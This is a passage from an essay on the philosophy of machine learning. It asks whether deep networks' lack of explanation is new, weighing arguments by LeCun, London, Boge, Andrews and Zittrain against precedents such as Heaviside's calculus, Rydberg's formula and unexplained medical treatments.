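| Radio (1890s) | Information theory | Maxwell's equations, which implied that radio waves exist | The fastest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages without error |
| Electronic computer (1940s) | Computer science | Symbolic logic and Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation | Why some problems seem to take too long for any computer |

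An obvious objection is that LeCun chose only inventions that now have a theory, which guarantees that a theory arrived in every case. General anaesthesia has gone without a full explanation for about 180 years, and no theory ever showed that the alchemists' recipes for gold worked. Theory can also come first. Albert Einstein described the process behind the laser in 1917, and nobody built a laser until 1960.

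LeCun's argument would still be good if he replaced "almost always" with "often". If working devices have often come before their theories, a missing theory is not a sign that something is wrong with a field. But his list is weak evidence that a theory of deep learning will arrive, and it gives very little indication of when.

Another objection is that earlier engineers could rely on natural science even when they lacked a theory of their own device. This is true of radio, since physicists had the equations for radio waves before anyone built a transmitter. It is less true of the telescope, and the farmers who bred maize had no science of heredity. Network engineers are somewhere in between, with calculus and probability theory but nothing like Maxwell's equations for the patterns in photographs or language. Deep learning therefore looks more like breeding or early medicine than like radio,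 which weakens LeCun's comparison but does not make deep learning unique.

The last column of the table also suggests what people could expect from a theory. Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, gives the maximum rate of a noisy channel as

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the channel carries, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. A telephone line that carries a range of 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second. Engineers who know this can stop looking for a cleverer code once they get close to the limit. The formula does not explain why a particular radio crackles, though. A theory of deep learning might similarly explain what training can achieve in general and still not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

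A theory can cover more than the invention that prompted it. Simon and colleagues point out that aerodynamics led to better aircraft and also helped people understand how birds fly. They hope that a theory of deep learning will help explain biological intelligence.

LeCun's practical argument is probably stronger than his historical one. He recalls that researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would find a good solution. Many switched to methods that were easier to prove things about. LeCun compares this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

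*Response to Yann LeCun* suggests that Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" implied. Rahimi accepts that alchemical methods are important because they speed up work and fix immediate problems. He says the problem is teaching rather than theory, because researchers talk about entire models instead of small building blocks and newcomers find the work mystifying. He asks for simple experiments and theorems that would let people share what they have learned. A field could provide these without a general theory, much as engine builders shared tables of cylinder sizes before thermodynamics.

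LeCun's argument concerns opacity in the broad sense, because the laws governing engines and wings were still unknown when people began using them. It shows that using something before anyone can explain it is not new, but it doesn't settle whether networks lack an explanation for the same reason that engines did.

### Treatments that doctors cannot explain

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case from medicine in 2019. His argument runs:

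1. Doctors are right to use a treatment whose mechanism is unknown if good trials show that it works.
2. Researchers can also test how accurate an opaque learned system is.
3. Therefore, doctors can be right to use such a system without an explanation of how it works.

One of London's examples is lithium, which doctors have used for half a century to stabilise patients' moods, although why it works is still uncertain. He also argues that a plausible explanation can be dangerous. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes a great deal of tissue, because they believed that taking more would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer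 and dying at higher rates than those who were not.

Critics often reply with the case of a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. This was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. But if a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, it might have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Rich Caruana and his colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight it gave to asthma.

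London draws a different lesson from this case. The network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, but doctors wanted to know who would die without that care. He would require developers to test a system for the exact decision it will inform, restrict it to that use, run trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

These rules are sensible and would catch many errors of this sort, but someone has to notice that the system is answering the wrong question, preferably before a trial puts patients at risk. This is easier to notice if people can see what the system has learned about asthma. So an explanation can help people decide what to test, even if the test is what finally justifies using the system.

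London also argues that preferring a less accurate system simply because it is easier to understand leads to deaths. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have to take this into account. A highly accurate system does patients no good if their doctors ignore it. This reply depends on how clinicians behave, and they might come to trust opaque systems as they have come to trust lithium.

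Work in astronomy supports London's position but also limits it. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers can show an opaque method to be reliable without explaining it, even for objects this hard to observe. But it adds that they should trust such methods only where other methods independently check the results. In a drug trial, researchers can check the results by seeing whether patients recover.

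Independent checks may be slow, however. Astronomers want to use machine learning because they collect data faster than they can analyse them. An image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 published in 2025 used observations from 2021. If astronomers checked every new image with the slower methods, they would lose most of the time they had saved. Checking a sample would be quicker, but they might miss errors in unusual cases.

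A pill also stays the same from one batch to the next, whereas a company can retrain its network every month. As the navy learned when it replaced lemons with limes, each change needs a new test. London's demand for continued checking includes these tests, though it makes relying on trials more work for learned systems than for drugs.

London's argument is a good reply to the claim that relying on unexplained systems is new or always irresponsible. It deals with opacity in the broad sense, but it does not show that lithium and a network are opaque in the same way, because in lithium's case people lack an undiscovered fact about the brain.

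### Artefacts with nothing hidden

That difference is the basis of the simplest argument that learned systems are new:

1. Whenever earlier makers could not explain an artefact that worked, some part, fact or law was hidden from them.
2. Nothing about a trained network is hidden from its makers.
3. Therefore, trained networks lack an explanation for a new kind of reason.

Bred organisms and evolved circuits do not refute the first premise, because breeders could not see genes and Thompson could not see whatever stored information in his chip. They do show that people have long used selection to make things whose inner workings nobody designed.

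SAT solvers and Wolfram's grids are better counterexamples. People can read everything in them, but nobody can fully explain why they succeed. A defender of the argument could reply that both run on computers, so perhaps computing as a whole created a new kind of opacity.

Even that claim is doubtful, because people were using mathematical methods that worked for unknown reasons before there were electronic computers. In the 1880s and 1890s Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English telegraph engineer, solved equations about electrical signals by treating "the rate of change of" as if it were an ordinary number, p. Suppose a quantity y starts at 0 and its rate of change plus y itself always equals 1. Heaviside would write this as (p + 1)y = 1, divide by p + 1, and expand the result:

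y = 1/p − 1/p² + 1/p³ − …

He took 1/p to mean "add up over time", which turns 1 into t, then t²/2, then t³/6, and so on. The answer is

y = t − t²/2 + t³/6 − … = 1 − e^(−t)

which is correct. Anyone could read every line of this calculation, and it did not depend on any undiscovered fact about the world. But mathematicians could not say why it was legitimate to divide by a rate of change, or when doing so would give a wrong answer. Thomas Bromwich published a justification in 1916.

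Heaviside's users were in much the same position as engineers who have a network's weights, even though a method of calculation is arguably not an artefact in the same sense as an engine. Both groups needed a better description of something they could already see.

The second premise also needs a qualification, because a network's success may depend partly on undiscovered facts about the world, as with the network that examines moles. The argument works best for the part of a network's success that doesn't depend on such facts.

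This argument is about the strict sense. It is right that networks differ in kind from engines and drugs, if we classify missing explanations by what would supply them. But Heaviside's method was an earlier case of the same kind. Networks differ from it mainly in how much there is to explain, since his whole calculation fitted on a page.

### Discoveries that come before concepts

Boge, who distinguished what a network has learned from how it learned it, argues that networks could create an "unprecedented" gap between discovery and explanation. His argument is roughly:

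1. To understand something in the world through a model, scientists need the parts of the model to mean something.
2. Scientists give meanings to a network's inputs and outputs, but not to its weights.
3. A network can nevertheless find patterns for which scientists have no concept yet.
4. Therefore, networks can lead to discoveries that scientists cannot explain, to an extent that earlier models could not.

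The equation for an object bouncing on a spring has one term for the spring's stiffness and another for friction. A physicist can use the friction term to explain why the bouncing dies away. A network trained on measurements of the same object might predict its position just as well, but no one would have chosen any of the network's parameters to represent friction.

Boge thinks the gap is most likely to arise when scientists are exploring without much theory, the network learns without labels, its discovery is unexpected, and making sense of the discovery requires radically new concepts. He expects particle physics to provide such cases. Physicists can train a network to compress records of ordinary collisions and then reconstruct them. If it reconstructs a collision badly, that collision may be unusual. Physicists could then have a collection of unusual collisions without knowing what they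 had in common. An earlier generation of physicists discovered the muon even though no theory had called for it.

### A precedent in the colours of hydrogen

Scientists have made successful predictions without the right concepts before. In 1888 Johannes Rydberg found a formula for the colours of light that hot hydrogen gives off:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here λ is the wavelength, R is a constant that Rydberg fitted to measurements, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers. With n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3, the formula gives about 656 nanometres, the wavelength of a red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Nobody knew what the whole numbers meant until 1913, when Niels Bohr proposed that an electron in an atom can have only certain energies. Each whole number labels one of these energies, and each colour comes from an electron's jump between two of them.

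Boge himself mentions Rydberg's formula as a model that predicts without explaining. A gap between prediction and explanation therefore lasted 25 years in one of the most successful areas of physics, so the gap in learned systems can be "unprecedented" only in its size or in how hard it is to close.

Arguably, the explanatory gap left by a network would be harder to close. Bohr could see the whole numbers in Rydberg's formula, and they were a very useful clue. If a network had predicted the same colours, the pattern of whole numbers might have been spread across thousands of weights, where no physicist would have noticed it. But physicists could have used the network to make many more predictions and looked for a simple formula that matched them.

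### Explanations that a network may contain

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, is in "rough agreement" with Boge but thinks that a network's weights may contain explanatory information that nobody put there. However, scientists usually cannot tell whether they do.

He considers a scientist who trains a network to forecast the weather, runs it once, and learns that there will be a thunderstorm. The network's calculation can be written as an argument:

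1. The temperature, air pressure and other inputs have certain values now.
2. Later weather depends on these values in the way the network's function specifies.
3. Therefore, there will be a thunderstorm.

The argument may explain the storm if its second premise includes a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, but not if it includes only a correlation. The scientist could have excellent evidence that the forecast is right and still not know which of these the premise includes. People who write a conventional weather simulation avoid this problem because they put the equations for moving air into the program themselves.

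Scientists sometimes find a law in a network. Pablo Lemos and his colleagues trained one on observations of the planets' orbits and then found that part of it was calculating Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's laws of motion. It was still an achievement, but the researchers did not find a new concept in a network that had started with none.

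Researchers can learn more about a model by running it many times with different inputs. In one study Beisbart discusses, a model trained on climate data reproduced the observed warming only when it received data on the effects of human emissions. The model combined decision trees, but the same approach works with networks and can identify a probable cause without anyone reading the weights.

Changing one input is informative only if the model has the relationship right and no other cause changes at the same time. Researchers often need to know a lot about the causes to be sure of both. They also have to choose which inputs to change, and in the worst case Boge describes, they would not know which combinations were worth testing. So Beisbart's reply shows how scientists can narrow many gaps, but it does not rule out the rare and difficult ones.

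### Whether machine learning is free of theory

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) attacks Boge and several other philosophers more directly. Andrews denies that machine learning is free of theory, using "theory" broadly to include any prior ideas about the subject. Nobody can generalise from observations without assuming something about how the observed cases resemble unobserved ones.

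David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorems make a similar point mathematically. Suppose three switches can be on or off, which gives eight combinations, and each combination has a label of 0 or 1. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the labels. A learning program is given seven of the labels and has to predict the eighth. Whatever those seven are, exactly two of the 256 assignments match them, one with 0 as the eighth label and one with 1. If every assignment is equally likely, no program can do better than chance. A program that does well in practice must be relying on some pattern in the labels, and its design must suit that pattern.

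Andrews's main example of success is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shape a protein folds into. DeepMind's engineers used knowledge of biology and chemistry to design it, rather than just feeding raw data into a general-purpose program. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists knew that when one amino acid changes during evolution, another that touches it in the folded protein often changes too. The engineers therefore gave the network the sequences of related proteins lined up side by side, which made these paired changes easier to detect. They also designed the loss to penalise shapes with impossible chemical bonds.

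Her example of failure comes from the study of gene activity in single cells. Biologists measure thousands of genes in each cell, then use software to reduce the results to a flat picture in which clumps of dots are supposed to show types of cell. Supporters praise the method for revealing patterns in the data without human bias. In 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. The picture obscured the shape and added groups that did not exist.

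Some distortion is unavoidable when cells are plotted as dots on a flat page. Four cells can all be equally different from one another, but nobody can draw four dots on a page so that every pair is the same distance apart. Someone has to decide which differences the picture should preserve, and to do that they need some idea of which differences matter.

Andrews makes a convincing general case that machine learning always depends on prior assumptions, but this may not defeat Boge's argument. Boge accepts that scientists have to interpret a network's inputs and outputs before they can learn anything from it. DeepMind's engineers knew a lot about proteins, but this did not guarantee that they would have a concept for every pattern the network found. Andrews also accepts that machine learning has changed where theory enters scientific work.

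The failed pictures of cells raise a different problem for Boge. They came from work that was exploratory and used no labels, so they met two of his conditions for a discovery that nobody can explain. Scientists need to make sure that the software did not create a pattern before they worry about lacking the concepts for it.

Boge's argument involves both senses of opacity. Physicists with a set of strange collisions would be ignorant of a fact about nature, in the ordinary way. They would also lack a description of what the network was responding to, even though they could read all of its weights. Having both problems may make the gap larger and slower to close, but Rydberg's formula suggests that this kind of gap is not new.

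### A new mechanism in every training run

A watchmaker who understands one watch also understands every other watch of the same model. Networks may be different:

1. Each training run produces a different set of weights.
2. An explanation of how a network works describes what its weights do together.
3. Therefore, an explanation of one network may not apply to the next.

If this is right, engineers could fall further behind with every new model, however good they become at explaining old ones. But the conclusion does not follow from the difference in weights alone, since swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights without changing the mechanism. It also requires that different training runs produce different mechanisms. The modular addition networks that used the Clock and Pizza methods show that this can happen.

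But there is a good deal of evidence that networks often end up alike, and Simon and colleagues review much of it. Some of it comes from the output of diffusion models, which make pictures by starting from random noise and removing it little by little. When researchers gave the same noise to diffusion models with quite different architectures, the models produced nearly identical pictures. This is striking because a program that makes pictures could satisfy its users in many different ways.

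Researchers have also found similar patterns of internal activity in networks with different starting weights, widths and architectures, and in networks trained on different collections of photographs. Even networks trained on images and networks trained on text have similarities, which seem to increase as the networks get larger and better. Some researchers suspect that good networks are converging on a single way to represent the world. In a few studies, the similarity extends to individual neurons.

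Networks may resemble each other simply because they mainly learn the structure of their data, and their data is similar. Photographs, sounds and sentences all come from the same world and share certain statistical patterns. For example, in many languages, a few words occur very often and most occur rarely.

However, it is hard to say how similar the networks are, because that depends on how researchers measure similarity. They usually compare which inputs each network represents similarly. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the first unit in one network need not correspond to the first in another.

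Suppose one network represents a cat, a dog and a lorry by the numbers 0, 1 and 10, and another represents them by 0, 1 and 3. If a researcher compares only each item's nearest neighbour, the networks match perfectly, because in both the cat and the dog are nearest to each other and the lorry's nearest neighbour is the dog. Comparing distances reveals a large difference, since the lorry is nine times as far from the dog as the cat is in the first network but only twice as far in the second.

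Real networks use thousands of numbers for each input, so there are many more ways to compare them. Simon and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gröger and others, who found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure used. They add that nobody knows exactly how widespread the convergence is. The evidence still counts, since agreement about which things are most alike is a form of agreement, but it doesn't justify assuming that one explanation will fit all networks.

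Similar internal patterns do not guarantee similar mechanisms. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both arrange numbers on circles but then use them differently. A researcher who has explained one network can reasonably use that explanation as a guide to what to look for in another, provided they check that it holds there.

Doctors have always relied on mechanisms that unique individuals share. Apart from identical twins, every patient has different genes, but aspirin blocks the same enzyme in nearly everyone. Finding out which mechanisms individuals share is a normal part of biology.

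This argument mainly concerns the strict sense, because engineers can read the weights of each new network as easily as those of the last. At most, it shows that there is more to explain. How much more depends on questions about similarity that researchers have not settled.

### Unexplained answers that feed into one another

The last argument concerns what happens when a society depends on many unexplained systems at once. Programmers who patch software in a hurry create "technical debt", a mess left for someone to sort out later. Zittrain adapted the phrase to "intellectual debt", for answers that people use but cannot explain. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2019) compares machine learning to a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, but one whose answers "appear to be consistently right". A later chapter with the same title (Zittrain, 2022) warns that the debt is "compounding quickly" in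 AI.

The argument that this makes learned systems new can be put as follows:

1. People who use an unexplained answer take a risk, because they may not know when it will stop being right.
2. Machine learning produces unexplained answers in a great many fields.
3. These answers increasingly become inputs to other systems, which can interact in ways nobody planned.
4. Therefore, the risks multiply in a way that they did not with earlier unexplained artefacts.

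Zittrain gives the example of two online booksellers. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the cheapest new copy of a book about flies cost more than $1.7 million on Amazon. Each day, one seller slightly undercut the other by setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's. The other set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's, perhaps because it did not own the book and planned to buy a copy if anyone ordered one. Each rule was reasonable alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every day. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million in about 41 days.

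The example shows that two systems can go wrong together when neither would alone. But neither rule was opaque, since each was a single multiplication. The problem arose because the rules interacted and nobody was watching. Planners could therefore face the same danger with systems that everyone understands.

Zittrain could reply that opacity makes such problems harder to fix. Eisen worked out both rules from a few days of prices and a little arithmetic. If the sellers had used networks that took hundreds of factors into account, he might never have found out why the price was rising.

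Medicine has long faced the problem of drug interactions. A doctor with 20 drugs to choose from could prescribe 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Nobody can run a trial of each one, so doctors discover many harmful combinations only after patients have taken them. Zittrain presents machine learning as an extension of this model of drug discovery to a seemingly unlimited number of other fields, so even by his own account the difference between machine learning and medicine is one of degree.

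A difference of degree can still be important. If one drug stops working, doctors can usually switch to another. But if a bank, its insurer and its regulator all rely on models that were trained on one another's outputs, they may have no independent way to notice a shared mistake. Fewer people may also look for explanations. Zittrain worries that companies, which own much of the data, may be satisfied with answers that work but that no one can explain, and that public funding may follow their lead.

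Intellectual debt is a form of opacity in the broad sense, since it accrues in the same way whether the missing explanation concerns the body or a network's weights. Zittrain does not think people should refuse to take it on. He points out that it would be absurd to turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, and that no one needs a theory of why an AI system's pizza recipe tastes good. He proposes that societies keep a kind of balance sheet of where they rely on unexplained answers. For widely used systems, companies might have to deposit their data and algorithms with academic institutions, so researchers could start looking for explanations where a failure would do the most harm.
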